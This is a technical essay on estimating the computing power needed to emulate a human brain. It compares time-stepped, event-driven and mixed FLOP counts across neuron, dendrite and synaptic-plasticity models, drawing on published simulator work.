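*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives separate time-stepped and event-driven estimates for the same brains. The time-stepped estimates assume that a program updates all neurons and synapses, typically every 0.1 ms. They cover two models. The simpler model has neurons that add up their input and leak charge, and synapses whose response to each spike rises and decays. The more complex one has five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, and synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen after use.

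Under the time-stepped rule, they conclude that a human brain would need a large cluster, but that systems such as xAI's Colossus could be large enough. They credit Colossus with a theoretical speed of more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. With 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and a 0.1 ms step, there are 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ synapse-steps per second, so a cluster running at that speed could do 10 to 100 FLOPs for each one.

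Their event-driven estimates are lower for every animal they consider, and they describe the reduction variously as "a couple", "a few" and "several" orders of magnitude. In the complex model, the reduction comes from the synapses. They still compute the neurons at every step, because the Hodgkin-Huxley equations describe continuous change and are hard to adapt to events. They add that the reduction could shrink in large, dense networks with a high overall spike rate, where a program has to track a vast number of events at once.

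Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. They also say that neither of their models sets an upper limit. Both omit long-term learning, so the emulated brain couldn't form new memories, and the chemicals that adjust the behaviour of whole circuits. This weakens the argument that a time-stepped budget is the cautious choice, because updating a simple synapse 10,000 times a second doesn't add the missing biology to the model. The extra FLOPs might be enough to cover it, but nobody can tell without an estimate of how much computation it needs, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that there is far less research on the computation required by synapse models than by neuron models.

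### Does the clock belong to the brain?

The main objection to the time-stepped count is that it measures a method of simulation, and the brain has no simulation clock. If a programmer halves the step to get a more accurate solution, the total doubles, although the brain being modelled has not changed. Sandberg and Bostrom already suggest that a simulation of gene activity, which changes over minutes to hours, could use longer steps than the simulation of the neurons. An estimator who accepts that also has to justify the step for a synapse by what the synapse does.

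A defender can reply that an estimate has to use methods that exist. No one has a method that needs less computation and is known to preserve everything relevant in a detailed synapse, and an estimator who assumes that one will be found is guessing. Sandberg and Bostrom make this argument when they call it conservative to assume no improvement in algorithms. They acknowledge that an improvement could be drastic, and give the example of a neuron model that Eugene Izhikevich published in 2003. It takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond, against 1,200 for the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, and by his count reproduces at least as many features of real firing. Whether an emulation could use such a shortcut depends on whether the discarded detail affects anything else in the network, such as the exact timing of spikes.

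The reply is reasonable for the electrophysiology row and those below it, but much weaker for the spiking network, whose total people quote most often. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves say that for some simple spiking models, a program can calculate the changes between spikes exactly and jump straight to the next spike. Zanichelli and colleagues go further and use event-driven updates even for some synapses that recover gradually between spikes. So at least some synapses that change between spikes can be simulated with less computation.

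Sandberg and Bostrom also depart from the time-stepped rule outside their table. To compare simulation programs, they use a formula from a 2007 review by Brette and colleagues that estimates how much computation each program needs. For a clock-driven program, the formula counts one update per neuron at each step and one delivery for each spike at each synapse. With 10¹¹ neurons, 10,000 synapses per neuron, a rate of 1 Hz and a step of 0.1 ms, the total is 10¹⁵ updates and 10¹⁵ deliveries per second. Updating every synapse at every step would take 10¹⁹ updates per second.

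## The mixed count: neurons by the clock, synapses by the spike

The formula that Sandberg and Bostrom take from Brette and colleagues is a mixed count. Several large simulators of spiking networks follow the same rule. In these simulators, updating the neurons can take more arithmetic than updating the synapses, even though a brain has thousands of times as many synapses as neurons.

### One time step

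Paolucci, Ammendola and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed simulation of polychronous and plastic spiking neural networks*, describe a program of this kind and credit the approach to a 2005 paper by Morrison and colleagues. Each of their model neurons sends its spikes to 200 synapses. Every synapse has its own delay of 1 to 20 ms, which represents the time a spike takes to travel down the axon. At each time step, the program does the following:

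1. It finds the neurons that crossed threshold in the previous time step and strengthens their input synapses, by an amount that depends on when each synapse last received a spike.
2. It sends each spike to the parts of the program that hold its target synapses, as a message with the neuron's identity and the time it fired.
3. It keeps the spike in a queue until the delay at each target synapse has passed.
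4. For every synapse where a spike is now due, it adds the synaptic weight to the target neuron's input and adjusts the weight downwards.
5. It advances every neuron by one time step, using the total input.

Only the last update covers the whole network, and it takes the same arithmetic whether a neuron received no spikes or fifty. All the other work happens at synapses whose sending or receiving neuron has fired. Learning adds to that work but doesn't require updating synapses at every time step. A synapse's weight changes once when a spike arrives and once when the target neuron fires, so if neurons fire at an average rate of 1 Hz, it changes about twice a second.

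Modha (2007) reports in *Supercomputing 2007* that C2, the cortical simulator he and Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan built at IBM, also updates neurons by the clock and synapses by the spike. Hardware limits made it impractical to update every synapse at every time step. In a second post, Modha (2007) considers a supercomputer with 32,768 processors and 8 terabytes of memory. To simulate a network the size of a rat's cortex on it in near real time, a program could use at most 16 bytes of storage and 175 FLOPs per second for each synapse. With 1 ms time steps, even one FLOP per synapse per step would take 1,000 FLOPs per second, almost six times the limit.

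The same allowance per synapse would give about 2 × 10¹⁶ to 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses of a human brain. This figure is based on the machine's capacity, so it is a poor estimate of how much computation the simulation needed.

*The Cat is Out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) reports later runs of C2 on 147,456 processors, with networks of about 10⁹ neurons and 10¹³ synapses. The simulations filled nearly all of the machine's 144 terabytes of memory, or about 14 bytes per synapse. Synapses in C2 take up memory even when they are silent and need no arithmetic.

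Large simulators use this method, but that is only weak evidence about the brain. Their designers chose synapse models that don't need updating between spikes, partly because other models would have taken too much computation.

### The formula

The mixed count, in FLOP/s, is

N × (c_n/Δt + K × r × c_s)

where

- N is the number of neurons
- c_n is the number of FLOPs needed to advance one neuron by one time step
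- Δt is the time step in seconds
- K is the fan-in, the number of input synapses per neuron
- r is the average firing rate in spikes per second
- c_s is the number of FLOPs per synaptic event

Izhikevich's neuron model, at 13 FLOPs per millisecond, is a common choice for large networks. It has two equations, one for the membrane potential and one for a slower variable that represents the neuron's recovery after a spike. For 10¹¹ neurons, 1 ms steps, an average rate of 1 Hz and one FLOP per synaptic event, the two terms are:

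- Neurons: 10¹¹ × 13 × 1,000 = 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s
- Synapses: 10¹¹ × K × 1 × 1 = 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with 1,000 synapses per neuron, or 10¹⁵ with 10,000

The total is therefore 1.4 × 10¹⁵ to 2.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Counting only the synaptic events would lower this total by a factor of 14 at the low end and 2.3 at the high end. Updating every synapse at every time step, at one FLOP per update, would raise it by a factor of about 70 to 400. So with a simple neuron model, the mixed count is much closer to the event-driven count than to the time-stepped one.

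### Why the neurons are not negligible

Pearlmutter thought firing decisions would be negligible, but Carlsmith points out that time steps outnumber spikes by about as much as synapses outnumber neurons. If neurons fire at 1 Hz and each time step lasts 1 ms, the program updates each neuron 1,000 times for every spike that arrives at a given synapse.

A neuron with 1,000 synapses, each receiving one spike per second, gets one synaptic event per millisecond on average. So in a typical time step, the program does one addition for the synapses and 13 FLOPs for the neuron. With 10,000 synapses, it does ten additions and the same 13 FLOPs.

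Pearlmutter's intuition holds when a program updates neurons and synapses on the same schedule. If it updates both at every step, a neuron takes 13 FLOPs per step and its 1,000 synapses take 1,000. If it computes both only for spikes, as in Sarpeshkar's estimate, the neuron again takes a small share of the computation. That share becomes large when the program updates neurons at every step but computes synapses only for spikes.

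Setting the two terms equal gives the firing rate at which synapses and neurons take the same amount of arithmetic:

r = c_n / (Δt × K × c_s)

With the numbers above, the two terms are equal at 13 Hz for 1,000 synapses per neuron and at 1.3 Hz for 10,000. In both cases the whole brain would have 1.3 × 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second, slightly more than the 10¹⁵ or so that Zhou and colleagues' energy figures allow. If that limit is right and an event takes only one FLOP, the neuron term is larger at any combination of fan-in and firing rate that the brain can sustain.

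This result depends heavily on the assumption of one FLOP per event. At 10 FLOPs per event, the break-even rates fall to 1.3 Hz and 0.13 Hz. Learning alone could lower them further. Each weight change in Paolucci and colleagues' program requires an exponential function, for which Izhikevich allows ten FLOPs. Two such changes per event, with the arithmetic around them, take roughly 30 FLOPs. At 30 FLOPs per event, a neuron with 1,000 synapses requires more arithmetic for its synapses than for the neuron itself at any rate above about 0.4 Hz.

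This may be why Modha wrote that synapses dominate storage, computation and communication. His statement fits the formula if synaptic events in C2 were frequent enough or each took enough FLOPs.

### The choice of neuron model

The neuron term also depends on how much detail the model includes. Carlsmith gives budgets for five ways of computing firing decisions, assuming that a program has to compute them once per time step. The last column of the table below adds the firing rate at which synapses would take as much arithmetic as neurons, with 10,000 synapses per neuron and one FLOP per event.

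| Model | FLOPs per update | Time step | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (the simple threshold function in many artificial networks) | 1 | 10 ms | 10¹³ | 0.01 Hz |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 ms | 10¹⁵ | 1.3 Hz |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10¹⁷ | 120 Hz |
| Deep network of Beniaguev and colleagues | 10⁷ | 1 ms | 10²¹ | 10⁶ Hz |
| Detailed cortical neuron of Hay and colleagues | 10¹⁰ (very rough) | 1 ms | 10²⁴ (very rough) | 10⁹ Hz |

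The Hodgkin-Huxley model takes about nine times as many FLOPs per step as Izhikevich's and ten times as many steps per second, so it takes 92 times as much computation. With Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second at one FLOP each would add less than 1% to the total. In the last two rows, the synapses could never require as much computation as the neurons, because neurons would have to fire a million times a second, and none do.

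Carlsmith uses 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for firing decisions, the same range as for synaptic transmission, and regards Izhikevich's model as a decent default. He thinks a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron would be overkill. He relies on Izhikevich's FLOP counts without having checked them.

Some tests support the simpler models. Brette and Gerstner (2005) tested the adaptive exponential model, or AdEx, which adds a sharp upstroke before each spike and a variable that slows firing under steady input. It predicted 96% of a much more detailed neuron model's spikes to within 2 ms. Real neurons are harder to predict. When researchers injected random currents into neurons in a dish, an integrate-and-fire model with a moving threshold predicted 82% of the spikes in an inhibitory cell but only 60% in a pyramidal cell, the main excitatory type in the cortex. Experiments that inject current into the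 cell body bypass the dendrites, so they can't show whether a model without dendrites is good enough.

The time step affects the neuron term as much as the neuron model does. Hansel and colleagues (1998) found that, with standard numerical methods, some simulated networks of integrate-and-fire neurons need time steps as short as 0.001 ms to synchronise correctly. At 13 FLOPs per step, steps this short would raise the neuron term to 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than a count of all 10¹⁵ synapses at every millisecond. However, the neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith typically uses 1 ms steps, and his networks of simple spiking neurons can recognise numbers and predict sequences. The neuron term therefore depends on the simulation method, as the time-stepped count of synapses does. It would shrink if a program did not have to update every neuron at every time step.

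### Dendrites at every step

Neuron models like Izhikevich's treat dendrites as wires that carry input to the cell body. Real dendrites can produce spikes, and a branch's response to several inputs together can differ from the sum of its responses to each. Modellers often represent this with sub-units, each of which adds up the input to part of the dendrites and applies a non-linear function to the sum. The cell body then combines the results.

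Carlsmith discusses an argument from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, that sub-units can't add much computation. Dendrites form a branching tree, so a neuron can't have more sub-units than inputs. Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, where an addition takes one FLOP and a non-linear function takes ten:

- Without sub-units, the neuron takes 1,000 additions and one non-linear function, or 1,010 FLOPs.
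- With ten sub-units of 100 inputs each, it takes 1,000 additions in the dendrites, ten more in the cell body and 11 non-linear functions, or 1,120 FLOPs.

If the program adds up all 1,000 inputs at every step, the ten sub-units add only 11%, and even one sub-unit per input would make the total only about 11 times larger. In a mixed count, the program adds up only the spikes, about one per millisecond if each input fires at 1 Hz, so each sub-unit's 11 FLOPs are large by comparison.

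If the program computes every sub-unit at every 1 ms step, ten sub-units raise Izhikevich's model from 13 FLOPs per step to 123, and the neuron term to 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. A hundred sub-units raise the neuron term to 1.1 × 10¹⁷, and a thousand to 1.1 × 10¹⁸. Ten sub-units add 11% when the estimate counts every input at every step, but here they multiply the neuron term by more than nine.

The number of sub-units a model needs is uncertain. The neuroscientist Stephen Baccus recalled estimates by his colleague Bartlett Mel that about five would be enough, which would make the neuron term 6.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Poirazi and colleagues (2003) compared two simple networks as substitutes for a detailed model of a pyramidal neuron. The network without sub-units already explained 82% of the variation in the detailed model's output, and adding a layer of sub-units raised this to 94%. Recordings from live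 animals give some reason for caution about relying on the simpler network, because Moore and colleagues (2017) found five to ten times as many spikes in the dendrites as in the cell bodies.

Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) provide the main evidence for a much higher figure. They trained artificial networks to reproduce the output of a detailed model of a cortical neuron, and needed seven layers with 128 channels each. Carlsmith estimates that running such a network takes about ten million multiply-adds per millisecond. Counting each as two FLOPs gives 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain, twice the rounded figure in his table. NMDA receptors stay open for an unusually long time, and when the researchers removed their currents from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

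More than half of the large network's arithmetic is in its first layer, which processes 1,278 synaptic inputs at 35 time steps. At a firing rate of 1 Hz, only about 45 of those 44,730 values would be spikes, and the rest would be zeros. The estimate for this neuron model therefore counts its synaptic inputs at every time step. Skipping the zeros would remove about 60% of the arithmetic but leave about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

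Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network an upper bound, since a smaller one might do the same job. Carlsmith does not treat the result as strong evidence on its own, but he considers dendrites the largest uncertainty in the estimate for firing decisions.

### Network size and the break-even point

Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026), in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, use the same two-part formula to compare spiking networks with models that represent whole populations of neurons by their average activity. In place of a fixed fan-in, they assume that each neuron connects to a fixed fraction p of the others, so K equals p × N. The cost of one simulated second is then

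N × c_n/Δt + c_s × r × p × N²

The neuron term grows in proportion to the number of neurons, but the synapse term grows with its square. The two are equal when

N = c_n / (c_s × r × p × Δt)

Bossard and colleagues use 2 FLOPs per synaptic event, a rate of 5 Hz and a connection probability of 0.1. The product of these three numbers is 1, so the break-even network size equals the number of FLOPs each neuron takes per second. The last column of the table below gives the number of synapses per neuron at that size.

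| Neuron model | FLOPs per step | Time step | FLOP/s per neuron | Break-even network size | Synapses per neuron at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 5 | 1 ms | 5,000 | 5,000 neurons | 500 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 ms | 13,000 | 13,000 neurons | 1,300 |
| AdEx | 28 | 0.1 ms | 280,000 | 280,000 neurons | 28,000 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1,200,000 | 1.2 million neurons | 120,000 |

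The human brain's size doesn't by itself show that synapses take most of its arithmetic, even though it has far more neurons than any network in the table. A human neuron doesn't connect to a tenth of the brain, which would require 10¹⁰ synapses per neuron. Bossard and colleagues note that with a fixed number of synapses per neuron, the synapse term grows only in proportion to N. The neuron term grows at the same rate, so adding neurons never changes which term is larger.

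The last column is therefore the one to use for the brain. At 5 Hz and 2 FLOPs per event, the range of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron is above the break-even point for the integrate-and-fire model, and most of that range is above it for Izhikevich's, but all of it is well below the break-even points for AdEx and Hodgkin-Huxley. At 1 Hz, every number in that column would be five times larger, so an Izhikevich neuron would need 6,500 synapses to break even.

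Changing the time step moves the break-even point because it changes only the neuron term. For the integrate-and-fire model, shortening the step from 1 ms to 0.1 ms raises the break-even network size from 5,000 to 50,000 neurons. Step size also affects comparisons between models. A Hodgkin-Huxley neuron takes 24 times as many FLOPs per step as an integrate-and-fire neuron, but 240 times as many per second because it takes ten times as many steps. Bossard and colleagues stress that these steps are illustrative choices for one simple numerical method, and that the models wouldn't be equally accurate at them.

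They also calculate the FLOPs needed to simulate a network of 50 brain regions, in which each neuron connects to a tenth of its own region and long-range connections are left out. With 1,000 integrate-and-fire neurons per region, a simulated second takes 3 × 10⁸ FLOPs, 83% of them for the neurons. With 10,000 per region, it takes 7.5 × 10⁹ FLOPs, and the neurons' share falls to a third. With AdEx neurons, the larger network takes 1.45 × 10¹¹ FLOPs, 97% of them for the neurons.

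Synapses again make up the larger share when we count the data a program reads and writes instead of its arithmetic. Bossard and colleagues allow 32 bytes for each synaptic event and 8 bytes each time the program reads or writes one of a neuron's variables. An Izhikevich neuron has two variables, so reading and writing both at every 1 ms step takes about 32,000 bytes per second. If the neuron has 10,000 synapses and each receives one spike per second, the synaptic events take 320,000 bytes per second. That is ten times as much data as the neuron needs, although the synapses need less arithmetic at one FLOP per event.

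## Does a synapse need computing between spikes?

The event-driven and mixed counts depend on a program being able to bring a silent synapse up to date when the next spike arrives. This is easy for only some synaptic processes.

### Exponential decay

A variable that decays exponentially shrinks at a rate proportional to its size. If its value is g now, its value after a time t is

g × e^(−t/τ)

where the time constant τ is the time it takes to fall to 37% of where it started.

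With τ = 20 ms, a variable that starts at 1 falls to 0.22 after 30 ms. A program with 0.1 ms steps computes this by multiplying by 0.995 three hundred times. The formula is a closed-form update, which gives the same answer in one calculation. However long the gap between spikes, it takes a subtraction, a division, an exponential and a multiplication, or about 13 FLOPs if an exponential takes ten, as Izhikevich allows.

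A variable that matters only when a spike arrives needs computing only then. The current at a synapse also matters between spikes, because it changes the neuron's membrane potential for as long as it flows.

### One conductance for the whole neuron

A synapse's current depends on its conductance, which measures how easily ions pass through its open channels. The conductance jumps when a spike arrives and then decays. A neuron with 10,000 synapses therefore seems to require recomputing 10,000 conductances at every time step.

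In fact it requires only one. Brette, Rudolph and colleagues, in *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, credit this shortcut to several earlier papers, including one by Lytton (1996). Suppose the conductance gᵢ of each synapse decays with the same time constant:

dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ/τ

Adding up these equations for all K synapses gives an equation of the same form for the total conductance G:

dG/dt = −G/τ

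The program stores only the total conductance, G. It shrinks G once per time step and adds the synaptic weight whenever a spike arrives. For example, if two synapses have conductances of 3 and 1, then after one time constant these decay to 1.10 and 0.37, which add up to 1.47. A total of 4 also decays to 1.47. The neuron's voltage depends only on the total, so the program doesn't need to track each synapse's conductance separately.

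With 10,000 synapses per neuron and 1 ms steps, updating each synapse's conductance separately would take 10 million multiplications per neuron per second. Updating a single pooled conductance takes 1,000 multiplications, plus 10,000 additions if each synapse receives one spike per second. For 10¹¹ neurons, pooling reduces the computation between spikes from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

Synapses with different time constants can't share a variable, so a model needs one pool for each type of receptor (the molecule that opens a channel when the chemical messenger binds to it). Four types would take 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If the model divides the dendrites into compartments with different voltages, each compartment also needs its own pools.

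Pooling synaptic responses that share a time constant would cut Sarpeshkar's estimate from 6 × 10¹⁶ to about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He allows 40 of his 50 FLOPs per synaptic event for the shape of the response. Pooling would replace those 40 with one addition per event, plus one multiplication per neuron at each time step.

### Plasticity that depends only on spikes

A synapse's effect also depends on its activity over the previous few hundred milliseconds. The standard model of this short-term plasticity, by Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram, gives the synapse a limited stock of transmitter. Each spike uses a fraction u of the available stock x, which then recovers with a time constant τ_r. The fraction u rises with repeated use and falls back with a time constant τ_f.

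If the last spike came a time t ago, the values for the new spike are:

- u′ = U + (1 − U) × u × e^(−t/τ_f)
- x′ = 1 − (1 − x × (1 − u)) × e^(−t/τ_r)

U is the fraction that a spike uses after a long rest. The new spike's effect is the synaptic weight times u′ times x′.

Suppose u stays at 0.5 and the stock recovers with a time constant of 800 ms. The first spike uses half of a full stock. If another arrives 100 ms later, the stock has recovered to 56%, so the second spike has 56% of the first one's effect. With a gap of one second, it would have 86%. The two updates and the final product take about 33 FLOPs per event, mostly for the exponentials, and no computation is needed between events.

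Paolucci and colleagues' program uses spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), a kind of learning that changes a synapse's weight only when one of its two neurons fires. A program can calculate each change from a trace, a number that jumps when a neuron fires and then decays. It uses the receiving neuron's trace to weaken the synapse when a spike arrives, and the sender's trace to strengthen it when the receiving neuron fires. If the sender's spike arrived 10 ms before the receiving neuron fired and the trace has a time constant of 20 ms, the synapse gets 61% of the maximum increase.

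Stapmanns, Hahne and colleagues (2021), in *Event-Based Update of Synapses in Voltage-Based Learning Rules*, show why updating a synapse only at spikes is exact for STDP. The weight changes only at the instants when one of the two neurons spikes, so the total change over time is a short sum over those spikes.

Calcium left over from earlier spikes keeps changing while a synapse is silent, but even this change can have a closed-form update. *Memory Maintenance in Synapses with Calcium-Based Plasticity* describes a model in which each spike adds calcium and the calcium concentration controls the synapse's strength. The program stores the calcium concentration, the synapse's strength and the time of the last spike. It updates them when a spike arrives, again after a delay when the resulting calcium enters, and when the receiving neuron fires. These updates are analytically exact because spikes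 alone determine when calcium enters. If the membrane potential also affected the calcium, the time since the last spike wouldn't be enough information.

### Learning from a changing voltage

Some learning rules depend on the receiving neuron's voltage at every moment, which is the problem Sandberg and Bostrom raise. The obvious solution is to update every synapse at every time step.

Stapmanns and colleagues instead keep one voltage recording for each neuron. When a spike arrives at a synapse, the program uses the recording to calculate how much the weight should have changed since the previous spike. The delay doesn't affect the network because no spike used the weight in the meantime.

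This saves calls to the synapse's code, but it only postpones the arithmetic if the program still goes through every recorded voltage for every synapse. Stapmanns and colleagues therefore also share the arithmetic across synapses. In many rules, the weight changes at a rate equal to the sender's trace multiplied by some function of the receiving neuron's voltage and spikes. Between two spikes from the sender, its trace decays from a known value, so the total weight change is that value multiplied by an integral that depends only on the receiving neuron and the time of the sender's last spike. The program can calculate pieces of this integral once and use them for all K synapses.

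The table below applies their formulas to one second of activity, in 0.1 ms steps, for a neuron with 10,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second.

| Method | Calls to synapse code | Calculations of weight change | Changes to the stored record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update every synapse at every step | 10⁸ | 10⁸ | 10⁴ |
| Wait for a spike, then go through the record | 10⁴ | 10⁸ | 10⁴ |
| Wait for a spike and share the integral | 10⁴ | 10⁴ | up to 10⁸ |

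Sharing reduces the number of weight-change calculations ten-thousandfold, but the program has to keep a partial integral for every different last-spike time and update all of them whenever a spike arrives. Each update takes little computation, but there can be as many updates as there would be weight-change calculations without sharing.

A running total would avoid most of them. The neuron's record could hold one integral that starts from a fixed time, and each synapse could store that integral's value at the synapse's last spike. Subtracting the stored value from the current one and rescaling gives the integral since that spike. The program would have to restart the total regularly to keep rounding errors small, but the work between spikes would then be done per neuron, not per synapse.

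Synapses can share a record only if the change between spikes doesn't depend in a complicated way on each synapse's own weight. Synapses with different delays need separate records. If a rule uses the voltage in a particular dendrite, each dendritic compartment also needs its own record.

Stapmanns and colleagues timed two learning rules. One of them, the Clopath rule, strengthens a synapse only while the receiving neuron's voltage is above certain thresholds, mostly around that neuron's own spikes, so the program can record only those periods. With 5,000 synapses per neuron, the event-driven version was much faster than updating at every step, and its run time was of the same order as that of ordinary STDP.

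The Urbanczik-Senn rule compares a neuron's spikes with the firing rate that its dendritic voltage predicts. The error never disappears, so every time step contributes to the weight change. Updating synapses only at spikes, without sharing the integral, gave little or no advantage, and in a network with only 100 synapses per neuron it was slightly slower than updating at every step. Sharing the integral made the simulation significantly faster. Stapmanns and colleagues then replaced the predicted rate with random spikes generated at that rate, which made the simulation 10 to 30 times faster, about as fast as STDP. The modified rule learned the one simple task they tested as well as the original did.

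Real synapses respond to voltage history, so rules like these may be common in the brain, though nobody knows whether the brain uses either one. Stapmanns and colleagues point out that the voltage dependence comes from channels and receptors. A model could represent these as variables of the neuron, and the program could then read them only at spikes.

### Reward signals and e-prop

A signal that reaches many neurons at once, such as dopamine released after a reward, can also change synapses between spikes. *Neuromodulated Synaptic Plasticity on the SpiNNaker Neuromorphic System* describes an event-driven implementation of this process for a machine built to simulate spiking networks. Each synapse has an eligibility trace, which records how recently its activity made it a candidate for change, and each neuron has a dopamine trace. The synapse's weight changes at a rate proportional to the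 product of the two traces.

Both traces decay exponentially, so their product does too. If they have values C and D and time constants τ_c and τ_d, the change over a time t is proportional to

C × D × T × (1 − e^(−t/T)), where T = τ_c × τ_d / (τ_c + τ_d)

With time constants of 1 second and 0.2 seconds, T is 0.17 seconds. If more dopamine arrives during the interval, the program applies the formula separately to the parts of the interval before and after the arrival.

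E-prop is harder to compute only at spikes because its reward-like error signal doesn't follow a simple curve. Bellec and colleagues published this learning rule in 2020 as a more biologically plausible approximation to the way engineers train artificial networks. The network's output neurons compare their activity with a target and send the error signal back. The original program updated every synapse's eligibility trace at every 1 ms step, multiplied it by the error signal, and added the result to a running sum. It used that sum to change the weight after each batch of training examples.

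Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues converted this to an event-driven rule in NEST, an open-source simulator. Each neuron still updates at every time step and records the error signal and its own sensitivity to input. The synapses record only spike times. At the first spike after a training example ends, the program goes back through the neuron's record and calculates the sum that the original rule would have built up step by step. It skips examples in which no spike arrived at the synapse.

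The conversion required few approximations. The original rule let some signals cross the network instantly, but NEST requires a delay, so the program realigns the records to compensate. In a task where the network had to decide which side had shown more cues, the two versions' errors at first differed by little more than floating-point rounding. The difference later grew, because a tiny discrepancy can push one neuron over its threshold and the extra spike can set off others, but both versions learned equally well.

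A second version, which Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues call e-prop⁺, changes the rule itself. It updates the weight at every spike, no longer resets the network between batches, and uses a simpler measure of error. It also discards the part of the record that comes too long after a spike, because the eligibility trace has nearly vanished by then. It matched the first version's test error on recognising handwritten digits from the spikes of a motion-sensitive camera.

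They ran both versions with up to 2 million neurons, and run time stayed nearly constant when they enlarged the network and the computer together. In these speed tests, the neurons ignored their inputs and fired at a fixed 5 Hz, so the large networks weren't learning a task. They also timed e-prop against simpler synapses, which were faster, rather than against the original time-driven rule.

"Event-driven" here refers more to when the program does the work than to how much it does. Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues' algorithms go through every time step since the last spike. Skipping silent examples helps only a little. If spikes arrive at random at an average of 1 Hz, a synapse receives none in 37% of one-second examples and 14% of two-second ones. The cutoff can save more. If the program ignored everything more than 100 ms after a spike, a synapse receiving spikes at 1 Hz would need 100 steps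 of arithmetic per spike instead of 1,000.

Stapmanns and colleagues' shared integral should remove most of the remaining per-synapse computation. Between two spikes, e-prop's eligibility trace depends on the sending neuron only through values known from the last spike. The receiving neuron's error signal and sensitivity are the same for all its incoming synapses. A program could therefore, in principle, do the continuous part of the calculation once per neuron.

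### NMDA receptors

NMDA receptors are present at most excitatory synapses in the cortex. At rest, magnesium ions block their channels, and the block weakens as the membrane potential rises. The current is

g × B(V) × (E − V)

where g is the conductance without the block, V is the local membrane potential, E is the voltage at which the current would stop, and B(V) is the unblocked fraction. By a common formula, B is about 0.04 at −70 mV and 0.5 at −20 mV. Input from other synapses can therefore raise the unblocked fraction more than tenfold while this synapse receives no spikes. The current itself rises only about threefold, because E is about 0 mV and V has moved closer to it.

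Brette and colleagues say that NMDA receptors and saturating synapses, where a second spike adds less because many channels are already open, can't use the pooling shortcut because they aren't linear. This seems too strict for the voltage block of NMDA receptors. All the synapses on one small piece of dendrite have the same voltage V, and therefore the same block factor B(V), so a program can add up their conductances and multiply the total by B(V) once.

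A synapse that saturates doesn't need computing between spikes either. When a spike arrives, the program can use exponential decay to find how many of the synapse's channels are still open, calculate the smaller jump, and add it to the pool. This requires a stored value for each synapse and more arithmetic per spike.

Most of the computation for NMDA receptors is therefore done per dendritic branch. B(V) contains an exponential, so calculating the current takes roughly 15 FLOPs per branch per time step. With 1 ms steps and 10¹¹ neurons, ten branches per neuron would take 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and a hundred would take 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Calculating the current separately for 1,000 synapses per neuron would take 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

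Calcium is harder to handle because NMDA channels let it into the small space around a single synapse. If learning starts only when the concentration there passes a threshold, it depends on both the shared voltage and that synapse's own history, so one integral per branch can't give the time each synapse spent above its threshold. The program may have to update the synapse step by step, but only while its NMDA channels are open, on the order of 100 ms after a spike.

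In *Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network topology interact with plasticity*, simulating ten minutes of cortical activity in a large, very detailed model with calcium-based learning took 2.35 million core hours (a core hour is one processor core running for an hour). That was about four times as much as the same circuit took without learning, and it included recording the state of every synapse once a second. This rough comparison suggests that learning needn't multiply the computation such a model requires by hundreds, though it doesn't show how much less computation the rest of the model could use.

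### Synapses with hidden variables

A synapse may also have to store more than its weight. The more easily a synapse changes, the better it stores new memories but the more readily it loses old ones. To resolve this conflict, Benna and Fusi (2015), in *Computational principles of biological memory*, give each synapse a chain of variables that represent chemical processes of different speeds.

They compare the chain to a row of beakers connected by tubes. The liquid in the first beaker represents the synaptic weight. Strengthening the synapse adds liquid, which gradually flows into the later beakers and can flow back. Each beaker is twice as large as the one before, and each tube is half as wide, so each variable changes about four times more slowly than the previous one. A few variables can therefore cover an enormous range of timescales. As a result, how long a memory lasts grows almost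 in proportion to the number of synapses, whereas in earlier models it grew with the square root of that number.

For the variable uₖ in the middle of the chain, the equation is

Cₖ × duₖ/dt = gₖ₋₁ × (uₖ₋₁ − uₖ) − gₖ × (uₖ − uₖ₊₁)

where Cₖ is the size of the beaker and the g's are the widths of the tubes on either side.

The equations for these synapses are linear with constant coefficients, so they have an exact solution and can be updated only when a spike arrives, even though they seem to need updating at every step. A ten-variable chain is equivalent to ten independent quantities that each decay exponentially, and updating them takes roughly 150 FLOPs per spike. Advancing the chain at every 1 ms step takes about 60 FLOPs per step, or 60,000 per second. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (2018) used these synapses in artificial networks that learn from reward, and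 advanced the equations step by step with the Euler method.

The exact solution no longer works when the model includes noise. A synapse has only tens of molecules of some of the proteins involved, so Benna and Fusi also study a version in which each variable can take only certain values. At every step, the program calculates each new value and randomly rounds it up or down. No simple formula gives the combined result of thousands of random roundings in ten connected variables, so the program has to compute the steps for every synapse.

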